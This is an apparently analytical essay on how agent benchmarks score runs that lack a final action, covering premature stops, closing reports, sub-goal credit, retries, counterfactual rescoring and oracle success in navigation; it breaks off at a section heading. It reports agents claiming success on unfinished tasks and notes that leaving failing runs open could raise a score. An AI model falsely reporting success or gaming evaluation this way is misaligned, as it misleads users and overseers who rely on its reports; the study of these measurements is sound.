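The coding runs of Shen and colleagues show that an agent can form a damaging wrong belief early. In one run, the agent confirmed a bug in the spacing of figures and read the relevant code at step 5. From there it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6 it decided that the problem lay elsewhere and searched for another file, and after that it succeeded in none of 32. The search itself did no harm, and the agent did not edit the code until step 23. In 35 of the 47 failed runs, the largest drop in success rate came at or before the first edit, and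 none of the 47 was lost only at the last step. Most of these agents needed a different fix rather than one more action, so we can't use these runs to estimate how often a wrong belief causes a missed terminal action. They do show that the last visible mistake can be a poor guide to the cause.

A high partial score also does not mean that only one action was missing. Jang and colleagues call a failed run a "premature stop" if the agent ended it before step 50 with a score of at least 0.67. These made up 23% of 422 failures by five commercial models, and 48% of the failures on single-app tasks. But on a task with 13 criteria, an agent can miss four and still score above 0.67. Each missing criterion may also take several actions to meet, so the score does not measure d.

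When an agent runs out of steps without reporting, we usually can't tell what it believed. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, separates missing reports from wrong ones for this reason. Its agents end a run by stating whether they succeeded. Astra correctly reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts, compared with 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 for two systems using Opus. Missing and wrong reports both lower these shares, so a low share does not necessarily mean poor judgement.

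The environment therefore did need only one more action, but this is weak evidence about the agent. A researcher could learn more by resuming the agent many times from just before the missed action, with the same history and no hint. Frequent success would suggest that the original miss was a slip. If the agent kept stopping at the same screen, it probably had a wrong belief about the task or a reason not to act. Telling it to press "Request" would spoil the test, because the agent had failed to notice that this action was missing.

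### How a benchmark should word its rule

A benchmark has to specify when a run ends, what it scores, and whether "recoverable" refers to the moment before or after an error. A rule for the remaining-budget test could read:

A run ends when the agent calls "finish", sends a message without a tool call, or has used N actions. The closing action counts towards N, and the agent cannot act after the run ends. To succeed, the agent must reach the correct final state and give a correct closing report. An error is avoidable if, immediately before it, the agent could still have succeeded within its remaining actions. It is repairable if the agent can still do so immediately after the error.

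Under this rule, the missing report, the ride request, the wrong report and the misdirected payment are avoidable but not repairable. If two actions are missing and only one step is left, the run can no longer succeed, so the last action is neither avoidable nor repairable. If researchers want to know what a particular agent would have done, they also need to name the agent and say how many times they resumed it.

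The part about messages matters because an agent may send one without meaning to finish. In *AGIBenchmark*, a text-only reply ends the run without a reminder, which would in effect reopen the run. *AGIBenchmark* records such a reply as a separate reason for ending and reports how often each model does it. Other recorded reasons include calling "finish", reaching a limit, and repeating the same action until the harness steps in. All of these runs count in the results, but an exception raised by the task's own code counts as a defect in the task.

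Rules about damage need the same precision, because a benchmark can make an error irreversible even when the environment does not. In one task in *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robotic manipulation benchmark, the run fails if a ball leaves its circle, even if the ball later rolls back. In another, submitting an incomplete layout does not use up an attempt, so the agent can correct the layout and submit again.

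Benchmarks also need to define their names for these errors. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as giving the final answer and then continuing to work, and "premature termination" as stopping before meeting the task's end conditions. The ride request is a premature termination. The agent that turned on the lamp and wandered until its budget ran out fits neither definition well, because it neither gave a final answer nor chose to stop.

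## How do benchmarks score a run that lacks its last action?

Benchmarks give a run that lacks its last action anything from zero to full marks. The score depends on which action is missing and on whether the evaluator checks how the run ended, the state it left behind or the steps along the way.

We can compare the rules with an invented example. An agent makes 100 runs, each on a task that requires a change in an app or on a website. It succeeds in 50. In 12 runs it makes every required change but never closes the run, and in 8 it closes the run without making the last change, such as pressing "Confirm". The other 30 runs fail earlier, and the agent closes all of them.

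### Zero without a proper ending

The strictest rule gives credit only to runs that ended properly. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule in tau²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers. The evaluator gives zero to any conversation that neither the agent nor the customer ended, whatever the agent achieved. VIGIL's B score is similarly strict because it requires a report.

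Under this rule, the agent in the example scores 50%. The 12 unclosed runs get zero because of how they ended, and the 8 others get zero because the last change is missing.

The rule makes sense because the state of an unfinished conversation may not be its final state. For example, a customer service agent that has refunded the right amount might issue a second refund two messages later. But the rule can penalise an agent for something the researchers did.

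Liu, Jiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a controller, a small model that chooses an agent's next type of action, such as asking the user a question or handing the case to a human. To get training data, they copied a conversation at a decision point, forced a different action in each copy, let the original agent continue for a fixed number of turns and then cut the conversation off. The evaluator gave these copies zero because neither side had ended the conversation, except when the forced action was handing over the case, which ends the conversation by itself. The resulting controllers chose to hand over the case at all 6,771 decisions in the retail and airline tests. The researchers concluded that the result didn't show whether a controller could choose actions well, because cutting the conversations short had made every other action look worthless.

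They could have recorded the shortened conversations as if the agent had chosen to stop, so that the evaluator would grade them. They decided against this because the agent had made no such choice, and called the result "a fabricated label rather than a measurement". They propose two repairs instead:

- Researchers can let every copy run to its natural end, at the cost that the cut-off was meant to avoid.
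- They can check the database and the agent's actions directly, and report the result as partial credit instead of the benchmark's own score.

They have not carried out either repair.

Their objection also applies to ordinary runs that use up their step budget. In the example, relabelling the 12 runs that lack the closing action as stopped by the agent would raise the score from 50% to 62%. Scoring under a stated rule that the closing action doesn't count also gives 62%, without implying that the agent knew when to stop.

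Relabelling is most misleading when a task requires no change to the database. If the right response to a customer is to refuse a refund, the database is already correct when the conversation starts. A relabelled run would then pass even if the harness had cut it off before the agent answered. A direct check of the database would have the same weakness, which is a good reason to report its result separately.

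### Scoring the final state

Other benchmarks score only what the agent leaves behind. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do web tasks for a person wearing a camera. For example, the agent may have to add the tortillas the person is using to an online shopping cart. The agent can end the run with "done", but success "does not require a clarification question or an extra submit action".

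A run succeeds if the state of the website when the run ends matches any acceptable state, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of items in the cart. How the run ended doesn't affect the result, so the 12 unclosed runs in the example pass and the score is 62%.

The 8 runs without the last change still fail. An agent also fails if it puts the right item in the cart but leaves a wrong one there, even if removing it would take one click. Chen, Yi and colleagues found many errors of this kind when a user changed a request after the agent had finished. The harness resumed the run with the new request and left the website as it was. In this setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 26 tasks that it passed when the same request arrived while it was still working. In 20 of the 26, it found a complete new answer but left extra entries in place.

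In one of these runs, the user asked for a tutorial on operating the iron, but the agent first saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts. It saved a suitable tutorial at step 9, then ended the run at step 10 without removing the first lesson, though it had steps left.

iOSWorld's rule is close to this one. Jang and colleagues ask the judging model whether the agent fully achieved the goal, and their instructions to the judge don't mention whether it issued "stop". An agent that reaches the 50-step limit with its work complete can therefore apparently pass. The exception is a task that asks for information, because the answer has to be in the agent's final message.

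Scoring the final state can hide an agent's inability to stop. The agent that turned on a lamp and then wandered around the house would pass if it left the lamp alone, while the agent that kept adding Excel sheets would fail. The result depends on what each agent happened to do in its spare steps, so a larger step budget could turn the first agent's success into a failure.

### Credit for part of the task

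A third group of rules gives credit for intermediate progress. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by the SeerRay team, introduces RealMobile, a benchmark that uses such a rule. Agents carry out its 100 tasks in 14 commercial apps on physical phones. The team objects that pass-or-fail scoring ignores partial progress.

It therefore divides each task into sub-goals, typically three to six, and gives them equal weight. One task has five sub-goals: look up trains from Beijing to Shanghai, choose the right one, find the driving time to its station, search for self-heating rice in a shopping app, and add the cheapest to the cart. An agent that does everything except add the rice gets 4/5, or 0.80.

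Suppose every task in our example has five sub-goals, and the 8 runs without the last change missed only the fifth, so they get 0.8 each. The 12 unclosed runs get full credit because closing the run is not a sub-goal. If the 30 earlier failures average 0.4, the agent scores 50 + 12 + 6.4 + 12 = 80.4 points out of 100. The earlier failures contribute 12 of those points, almost twice as many as the runs that missed only the last change.

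RealMobile also has vetoes, which give the agent zero for a task if it messages the wrong person, deletes user data or makes an unauthorised payment, however many sub-goals it completed. If 5 of the 30 early failures had triggered a veto, the score in the example would fall by two points to 78.4%. ToolSandbox, the main benchmark used by Liu, Jiao and colleagues, similarly sets the whole score to zero if the agent takes an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

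With a veto, an agent that omits the last action can score higher than one that takes a harmful last action. An agent that doesn't press "Send" might get 0.8, while one that sends the message to the wrong person gets zero. Under pass-or-fail scoring, both get zero.

The score depends heavily on where the list of sub-goals ends. In RealMobile, the SeerRay team ends payment tasks at the final confirmation page to avoid spending real money. The agent that stopped at the "Request" button in iOSWorld would therefore have reached the end of a comparable RealMobile task. If the missing change in all 8 runs of our example were a payment handled this way, those runs would count as successes. If the agent still had to close its runs, however, the score would be 58%.

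A list of sub-goals can also leave out the last action by accident. One RealMobile task asks the agent to find three songs in a playlist on Xiaohongshu, a social media app, and add them to "Favorites" in QQ Music. The published sub-goals are to find the playlist, open QQ Music, search for three songs, and make sure they are the ones from the playlist. None requires the songs to be in "Favorites", so an agent that stopped after searching for the right songs could apparently score 1.00.

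Benchmark designers also choose whether an agent keeps credit for progress it later undoes. Jang and colleagues tried a version of their judge that evaluates each step separately and never withdraws credit once the agent has met a criterion. On 128 runs, it gave a mean score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human annotators. It wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the judge given the whole run. They kept the whole-run judge.

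Their main result is the pass rate, but they use partial scores to sort the commercial models' failures into premature stops and two other categories:

| Category | How the run ended | Partial score | All failures | Single-app tasks | Multi-app tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature stop | Before step 50 | At least 0.67 | 23% | 48% | 24% |
| Gave up | Before step 50 | Below 0.67 | 26% | 38% | 21% |
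| Budget exhausted | At step 50 | Any | 51% | 14% | 55% |

The ride request run counts as a premature stop. If the agent had reached the same button at step 50 instead of step 8, the run would count as "budget exhausted", along with runs in which the agent made almost no progress. Jang and colleagues didn't separate agents stuck in loops from agents still making progress, because their automatic test also flagged harmless repeated scrolling.

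The boundary between the first two categories is also somewhat arbitrary. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one planning task after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, which counts as having "given up", but a score 0.02 higher would have made the run a premature stop. A single missing action can also make an agent fail several criteria. If two of a rubric's four criteria depend on the final tap, an agent that omits only that tap scores 0.5 and counts as having given up. The categories can therefore help researchers find missed terminal actions, but not count them.

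### Letting the harness close the run

A harness can also prompt the agent for its missing last action. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) does this for web research, where the last action is giving the answer. It tests 16 models on the same 100 tasks, with a budget of 120 rounds per run. When a model decides to finish or uses up its budget, it writes an answer based on everything it has seen.

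Sometimes this answer is unusable, for example because it is empty or contains only a tool request. If the agent has already gathered usable evidence, the harness then prompts it up to twice for a final answer without tool access, and records that the answer came from this recovery step. If there is no usable evidence, the harness keeps the invalid output. Confirmed empty outputs score zero.

Of the 1,600 runs, 1,567 ended with a direct answer, 20 with a recovered answer and 13 with an invalid fallback. The recovery step affected only 1.25% of runs. The direct answers can include ones that a model wrote only when its budget ran out, so the agents may have recognized when to finish in fewer than 1,567 runs.

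A forced answer is better evidence than a relabelled run, since the model produces the answer itself. But the harness helps by signalling that it is time to finish, which an agent that drifts after completing its work has failed to detect. If we forced the agent in our example to close its 12 open runs, its score would be between 50% and 62%, depending on how many it closed correctly. The 8 runs without the last change would still fail, because an agent without tools can't make that change.

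In coding tasks, a harness could score the final state without asking the model to submit anything. When the budget runs out, it would run the tests on the files as they are. The agent may be in the middle of an edit at that point, though, so the code could be worse than it was a few steps earlier.

Having the harness make the last change is riskier in other environments. For example, pressing "Request" for the agent would order a ride that the agent may have had a reason not to order. If the task then passed, the pass would be partly due to the harness.

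### Crashes and retries

Some runs end because a server fails or a model provider doesn't respond. A benchmark can count these runs as failures, exclude them or repeat them. Chen, Yi and colleagues calculate the success rate without infrastructure failures or runs that lack evidence of the final state, and report those runs separately. This rule did not affect their main comparison, because every model had a scored result on all 200 tasks.

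It isn't always clear whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for operating graphical software, failed all 600 of its runs in EgoUseBench. It gave malformed responses and used action names that the harness didn't support. The runs counted as failures because each left a state that the evaluator could score. Chen, Yi and colleagues point out that they tested the model through their shared interface, not one designed for UI-TARS. The zero is a fair score for the model in that harness, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could operate a website through an interface it was trained to use.

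Excluding runs also changes the denominator. If a benchmark excluded the 12 unclosed runs in our example, the score would be 50/88, or 56.8%. If the agent had also left 10 of the 30 early failures open, the score would rise to 50/78, or 64.1%, which is higher than the 62% it gets when scored on final states. An agent could therefore raise its score by leaving runs open when they go badly. A benchmark should exclude a run only for reasons outside the agent's control, and should report how many runs it excluded.

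Another option is to report a range. Liu, Li and Tan check each part of an answer against the web pages the agent cited. If none of the cited pages loads, for example because of a timeout, they label that part "unverifiable". They give it no credit in the main score but count it as correct in their "Upper Score". Gemini-3.1-Pro is behind Nemotron-3-Ultra on the main score (38.51 to 43.35) but ahead on the Upper Score (50.15 to 48.53), so their ranking depends on how many of the unverifiable parts are correct.

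Retries can bias a score too, depending on what the harness repeats. Repeating a timed-out request to a model provider does little harm, since the agent never received a response. Repeating a whole run because it failed gives the agent a second attempt at the task. If the agent in our example had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, repeating its 50 failed runs once would raise the expected score from 50% to 75%. Repeating only the 12 unclosed runs would raise it to 56%.

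Liu, Li and Tan's harness repeats failed model requests automatically, but it returns failed web requests to the agent as error messages, which the agent has to handle. If the agent writes an action in a format that the harness can't repair, correcting it uses up one of the 120 rounds. A crashed process gets a second attempt, and the harness can resume from a saved checkpoint up to three times. The comparison always includes exactly one run for each model and task.

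Even a rule that repeats only crashed runs can favour some agents. Long runs are more likely to crash because there is more time for something to go wrong. If the harness restarts from the beginning after every crash, the runs that finish will tend to be shorter than the agent's typical run. This would raise the score of an agent whose successful runs are usually shorter than its failed ones. Resuming from a checkpoint avoids most of this bias because the agent keeps its earlier progress and mistakes.

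### When the rule changes the ranking

Suppose a second agent attempts the same 100 tasks. It succeeds in 56 runs, lacks only the closing act in 3 and only the last change in 1, and fails earlier in 40. Its early failures also complete 40% of the sub-goals on average.

| Rule | First agent | Second agent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing act required | 50% | 56% | Second |
| Unclosed runs excluded | 56.8% | 57.7% | Second |
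| Harness prompts for the closing act | 50–62% | 56–59% | Depends on the responses |
| Final state only | 62% | 59% | First |
| Closing act required, but the task ends before the last change | 58% | 57% | First |
| Equal credit for sub-goals | 80.4% | 75.8% | First |

The second agent more often completes tasks and closes them properly, while the first more often gets the environment into the right state. Ignoring the closing act reverses their order because the first agent has 6 fewer successes but 9 more runs that lack only that act. If both agents had the same number of such runs, their scores would have risen equally and the order would not have changed.

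Sub-goal credit can reverse a ranking for reasons unrelated to the last action. If the second agent's early failures had completed 60% of the sub-goals instead of 40%, it would score 83.8% and be ahead again, with the same number of successes and near misses.

The RealMobile results in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* include a reversal of this kind. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking completed more tasks than UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B (26% versus 21%) but had a lower average sub-goal score (39.0% versus 44.6%). The two models differ by only five completed tasks, and the SeerRay team notes that results on the benchmark vary considerably between runs, so this is weak evidence about which model is better.

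We can use these figures to check whether near misses explain the reversal. If every successful run has a sub-goal score of 1, the average score of the failed runs is (progress − success) / (1 − success). This gives about 0.18 for GUI-Owl and 0.30 for UI-Venus. A run that misses one of three to six sub-goals scores at least 0.67, so fewer than half of either model's failures can have missed only one. UI-Venus got further on average in the tasks it failed, but most of those failures lacked more than the last step.

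## How is a run rescored as if its last action had been taken?

In counterfactual scoring, researchers change the last action in the record of a finished run and calculate the score the run would then have had. This is simplest when the missing action is a report, because a report changes nothing in the environment, so only the verdict on the report changes. A missing tap on "Request" is harder to fill in because the researchers would have to know how the app would have responded.

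Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual scoring to VIGIL, the simulated houses in which an agent must end every run with a report. They compared 20 models on the same 1,000 tasks and rescored the runs of 10 of those models.

### Two scores for one run

VIGIL has eight types of task, with 125 tasks of each type. Four types test a single ability: clicking on a named object, walking up to a visible object, finding an object that is out of view, or stating whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. Agents get 5 to 20 steps for these. The other four types combine several abilities, such as finding an object and then opening it, and agents get 25 to 40 steps.

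VIGIL's score for world completion, W, is 1 if the house meets the task's condition when the run ends. Its score for benchmark success, B, also requires a matching report:

B = W × M

Here M is 1 if the last action is a report that matches the state of the house, and 0 otherwise.

In seven of the eight types, the matching report for a completed task is "success". If the agent has not completed the task, an honest "fail" also matches, but B is still 0 because W is 0. In the state-checking tasks, the report must be the exact label, such as "closed", so "success" is always wrong. W is 1 in these tasks if the object's state is visible when the run ends.

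For InternVL3.5-38B, the gap W − B is 399 − 174 = 225 runs. The agent gave no report in 201 of these and a wrong one in the other 24.

A small gap does not always mean that an agent reports well, because the gap can't be larger than W. When InternVL3.5-38B had to find an object and then use it, it met the condition in only 9 of 125 runs and reported none of them correctly, yet its gap was only 7.2 percentage points. Dividing B by W avoids this problem by giving the share of runs meeting the condition that the agent reported correctly. Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both have small gaps (4.1 and 1.3 points), but Claude-Sonnet-4 correctly reported 84% of these runs and Gemini-3.1-Pro 98%.

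### Changing only the report

Chen and colleagues recalculated B under three policies for the final report:

- The report is always "success".
- The report is a random choice between the two labels that the task allows, such as "success" and "fail", or "open" and "closed".
- The report is always correct.

Each policy overwrites the agent's report, or adds one if the agent gave none. It does not change the actions, the final state or the time the run ended.

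One state-checking task, about a closed microwave, shows which failures rescoring can repair. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the microwave in view but reported "open", so a correct report would turn its failure into a success. Claude-Sonnet-4 moved away from the microwave before reporting "closed". That answer was correct, but W was 0, so no change to the report could make the run succeed.

We can work out B for two of the policies without looking at individual runs. If the report is always correct, B equals W. If it is random, it is right half the time, so the expected value of B is W/2.

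| Model | Actual reports (B) | Random | Always "success" | Always correct (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4% | 28.8% | 45.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.8% | 23.4% | 35.0% | 46.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 37.1% | 20.2% | 28.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.2% | 21.0% | 30.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (thinking) | 26.4% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.7% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 29.2% |
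| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 21.3% | 14.8% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 21.1% | 12.6% | 16.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 18.9% | 19.6% | 28.9% | 39.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 17.4% | 20.0% | 29.1% | 39.9% |

Always reporting "success" raises the scores of only two models, InternVL3.5-38B and the standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B. Both often ran out of steps without reporting. They also scored below the random policy, which chooses its report by coin toss at the end of every run and which Chen and colleagues describe as a lower bound.

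### Why "success" lowers most scores

InternVL3.5-38B ended with W = 1 in 399 runs, but 108 of those runs were on state-checking tasks, where "success" is the wrong label. That leaves 291 successes, or 29.1%.

The policy raises the score from 174 to 291. It adds 186 successes in the other seven task types, where the agent had met the condition without reporting it correctly, but loses 69 by overwriting state-checking reports that were correct.

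The same subtraction reproduces the "always success" score of all ten models. The policy can't lower a score outside the state-checking tasks, because every run with B = 1 on the other tasks already ended with "success". The eight falls in score therefore come entirely from lost state-checking answers. GPT-5.4, for example, gains 19 successes and loses 90.

The falls for GPT-5.4 and Claude-Sonnet-4 are poor evidence that these models give wrong reports more often than they omit reports, although Chen and colleagues interpret them as confirmation. Both models do give many wrong reports, but Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best reporter of the ten, has the largest fall, at 10.6 points, compared with 7.1 for GPT-5.4 and 5.1 for Claude-Sonnet-4. It loses the most because it had 113 correct state-checking answers to overwrite.

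### Filling in only the missing reports

To measure how many successes a model lost through missing reports, we should keep the reports it made and add a correct one only where it met the condition and gave none. Chen and colleagues did not include this policy, but we can calculate its results from their published counts. InternVL3.5-38B had 174 successes and 201 runs in which it met the condition and gave no report. If each of those 201 runs had ended with the correct label, it would have had 375 successes, or 37.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro had only 4 such runs, so its total would rise from 564 to 568, or 56.8%.

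This may still be too generous to InternVL3.5-38B. In a state-checking task, the label is the answer, so an evaluator that fills it in does the whole task for the agent. RoboBrain2.5-4B, another model tested, is an extreme case. It had W = 1 in 94.4% of its state-checking runs and B = 1 in none, because it reported only "success" or "fail". An evaluator that supplied the correct labels would credit it with 118 answers it never gave.

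A stricter method is to add "success" where a report is missing and change nothing else. The state-checking runs would then still fail. The published counts don't divide the 201 missing reports by task type, but they do limit the possibilities:

- InternVL3.5-38B met the condition in 39 state-checking runs without a correct report, so at most 39 of the 201 are state-checking runs.
- It did so in 186 runs of the other types, so at least 201 − 186 = 15 of the 201 are state-checking runs.

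Adding "success" would therefore be right in 162 to 186 of the runs, which gives a total of 336 to 360 successes.

| Rule for the final report | InternVL3.5-38B | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the actual reports | 17.4% | 56.4% |
| Replace every report with "success" | 29.1% | 45.8% |
| Add "success" only where a report is missing | 33.6–36.0% | 56.4–56.8% |
| Add the correct label only where a report is missing | 37.5% | 56.8% |
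| Replace every report with the correct one | 39.9% | 57.7% |

The third rule comes closest to estimating the result if the agent had closed the run, with nothing else changed. Under this rule, missing reports lowered InternVL3.5-38B's score by about 16 to 19 percentage points. The published figure of 29.1% understates the loss because the policy behind it also turns correct answers into incorrect ones.

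The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. InternVL3.5-38B ranks last of the ten on its actual reports, fourth under the "always success" policy, which changes every report to "success", and fifth if we add only the missing labels. It leads Doubao-Seed-1.8 under "always success" (29.1% to 28.6%) but trails it with only the missing labels added (37.5% to 38.8%). On actual reports, Qwen3-VL-32B scores higher in its thinking mode than in its standard mode (26.4% to 18.9%). With the missing labels added, the standard mode leads by 35.5% to 28.5%, because it met the condition more often but made no report in 166 of those runs.

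Most of InternVL3.5-38B's gain from rescoring comes from very simple tasks. Of the 225 runs that account for the difference between its W and B scores, 79 only required it to click on an object and 49 only required it to walk up to one. A benchmark with fewer such tasks would show a smaller gain, even if the agent were just as bad at ending its runs.

### What a filled-in report leaves open

Rescoring does not show whether the agent would have stopped at the right time, as Chen and colleagues point out about runs that used up their step budget.

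The added report also puts the run one action over its budget. To stay within the budget, the report would have to replace the agent's last action, which could change the final state. In the walking tasks, for example, the agent has to get within 1.5 metres of an object. If it came within range only on its last step, replacing that step with a report would leave it too far away. The agent needed two more steps and had only one left, so this would be an ordinary unfinished task. The published results don't give the number of such runs, but it is probably small for InternVL3.5-38B, which usually kept moving after meeting the condition.

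Rescoring also uses information that no one has during the run. InternVL3.5-38B gave no report in 717 of its 1,000 runs, and it had met the condition in only 201 of those 717. A harness that couldn't see the hidden state and added "success" to all 717 would make at least 516 false claims. B would still rise, because a run with W = 0 scores zero whether the agent claims success, admits failure or gives no report. Forcing reports could therefore raise B while making the agent much less trustworthy to a user who relies on its reports.

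Rescoring helps with missing reports and false reports to different degrees. InternVL3.5-38B failed to report in 50% of the runs where it had met the condition, and it reported in 14% of the runs where it had not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 1% and 86%. Adding the missing reports would raise GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points, to 25.1%. Correcting its false reports as well would raise it to 29.2%. GPT-5.4 gave false reports in 54% of its runs, but it had met the condition in only 41 runs, so most of the false reports came from runs where it had not done the work.

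When Chen and colleagues ran InternVL3.5-38B on the same tasks again, the share of runs that used up the budget without a report was still about 66%. It was 68% when they removed from the prompt two warnings against unsupported claims of success. The missing reports are therefore unlikely to be mostly chance slips or a reaction to those warnings.

### Does better feedback fix the reports?

An agent might fail to report because it wastes its steps bumping into furniture. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran the ten models with two signals after each action, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Neither signal indicated whether the agent had finished the task.

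Four models improved substantially. W rose by 13.9 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 12.1 for Doubao-Seed-1.8, with similar gains in B. For Qwen3.6-27B, B rose by 12.1 points and W by only 8.0. The share of its runs without a report fell by 17.6 points, so the extra successes came partly from submitting reports in runs where it previously would not have. Trouble moving around probably caused some of its missing reports.

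The feedback helped the models with the most serious reporting problems much less. With it, InternVL3.5-38B ran into a blocked path 7.4 times per run instead of 11.9, but the share of runs without a report rose by 0.7 points. Claude-Sonnet-4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of missing reports rose by 8.5 points and B rose by only 0.9. It became less likely to report without getting much better at the tasks. GPT-5.4 still gave false reports in about half of its runs.

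### Oracle success in robot navigation

Robot navigation researchers had a similar measure years before VIGIL. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through a building reconstructed from photographs. A typical instruction is to go upstairs, pass a piano and wait by some antlers on the wall. The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal.

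Anderson, Wu and colleagues regarded stopping as a fundamental part of the task because it shows that the agent has recognised the goal. To measure navigation separately from stopping, they also scored each agent as if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. The result is now called the oracle success rate, because the agent is scored as if someone who knew the goal had told it when to stop. Misra, Langford and Artzi had already used the same rule. On the test set, the trained agent had a success rate of 20.4% and an oracle success rate of 26.6%. People scored 86.4% and 90.2%, so they too sometimes walked past the goal.

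A survey by Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, gives the current formulas. If p_t is the agent's position after step t, g is the goal and T is the last step, then a run counts as:

- a success if the distance from p_T to g is at most 3 metres
- an oracle success if the smallest distance from any p_t to g is at most 3 metres.

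The survey interprets a large gap between the two rates as a sign that agents have difficulty learning when to stop.

A working group on navigation research rejected this kind of credit for the main score. Its report, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), recommended giving every agent a "DONE" action and judging its position when it uses that action, "not at some favorable preceding time during the episode". An agent that never uses it fails, however close it came to the goal. The group argued that an agent should understand that it has reached the goal, not merely stumble upon it.

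In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Qi and Wu (2023) tried to turn some oracle successes into real ones. They trained a second model to pick out, from the path an agent had taken, the place the instructions described. Unlike the oracle, this model isn't given the goal's location, so a robot could in principle use it.

### Final state or any point on the path?

Oracle success is more generous than VIGIL's rescoring, which adds a report to the state in which the agent ended. Under oracle success, the evaluator can choose an earlier moment and ignore everything the agent did afterwards. Any run that ends at the goal has also reached it, so the oracle rate is always at least as high as the rate based on the final position.

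*How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) gives enough detail to compare three rules on the same 50 runs. The agent used GPT-6-Astra, a recent OpenAI model, and had 100 steps per run.

| Rule | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ended at the goal and the harness accepted its stop | 18 | 36% |
| The agent ended at the goal | 26 | 52% |
| The agent was at the goal at any time | 31 | 62% |

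The second rule adds eight runs in which the agent was at the goal when its budget ran out and needed only an accepted stop to succeed. In one, the agent ended 0.68 metres from the goal, but its last decision was to move forward. The third rule adds five runs in which the agent reached the goal and then left it. Stopping at the end would not have made those runs successful, because the agent would first have had to return to the goal.

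We can express the same difference with d, the number of actions an agent still needs to finish the task. The second rule credits runs in which d is at most 1 at the end, and the third credits runs in which d was 1 at any time. Oracle success therefore shows that the agent had a chance to finish, but not that it was still one action away when the run ended.

Wandering can also raise the oracle success rate. Extra steps never lower the rate, because they can't move the path's closest point farther from the goal, and they may bring it nearer. In Room-to-Room, even an agent that set off in a random direction had an oracle success rate of 18.3%, compared with a success rate of 13.2%.

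Search methods can greatly inflate the oracle success rate. Speaker-Follower, an early navigation agent, could explore many candidate routes before choosing one. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists its success rate as 53%. Its oracle success rate was 64% when the evaluator counted only the chosen route, and 96% when it counted every place the agent had visited. *The Regretful Agent* (2019) reports that the agent travelled an average of 1,257 metres per run with this search, compared with 15 metres without it. An agent that covers most of a building will almost certainly pass the goal, so the 96% is weak evidence that it could follow directions.

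Crediting any point on the path can also make a worse system look better. *C²Nav* (2026) tested a navigation system on 100 tasks with and without some of its components. Removing one raised the oracle success rate from 41% to 43% but lowered the success rate from 31% to 26%.

The measure makes even less sense when an agent changes things for a user. If an agent puts the right item in a shopping cart and then removes it, the user doesn't benefit from the cart having briefly been correct. VIGIL mostly avoids this problem by checking the final state, except in tasks where the agent has to find an object. Once the object has come into view, W stays at 1 even if the agent turns away. InternVL3.5-38B has 17 such runs without a correct report, so a few of the successes we added to its score may be closer to oracle successes.

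The gap between success and oracle success is now small for at least one system. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model 500 actions per run and let it decide when to look, move and stop. At its highest reasoning setting, its success rate was 81.3% and its oracle success rate was 83.7%. In 7 of the 300 runs, the agent passed within 3 metres of the goal but still failed, and in 49 it never came that close. In one of the 7, the agent chose to stop 12.3 metres from the goal, beside a doorway that fitted its idea of the destination, so it failed by taking its final action in the wrong place rather than by omitting it.

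The two GPT-6-Astra tests differ in their budgets, tasks, reasoning settings and harnesses, so we can't tell which difference explains the smaller gap. The step budget is a plausible factor, because the agent ran out of steps in 29 of 50 runs with a 100-step budget but issued a stop in at least 96 of every 100 runs with a 500-step budget. In the smaller test, the harness could refuse a stop request, so a run could end without a stop even if the agent had tried to stop.

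Oracle success can also be too strict, because a recorded path doesn't include places the agent would have reached if it hadn't stopped too early. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum et al., 2026) reports an average success rate of 53.3% and an oracle success rate of 62.2% for its navigation model. Giving one trained version an oracle that decided when to stop raised its success rate from 53.6% to 72.5%. That gain is about twice the gap between the average success and oracle success rates, probably because the oracle also kept the agent from stopping before it reached the goal.

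## Which errors can no longer be undone?

An agent can no longer undo an error if no action available to it would restore what the error changed. This may be true of a wrong payment or deletion, but an agent's failure to repair an error doesn't prove that the error couldn't be undone.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) first checked whether each of 129 errors could be repaired. They then put 12 models in the situation just after each error to see which would repair it.

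### Establishing whether a repair exists

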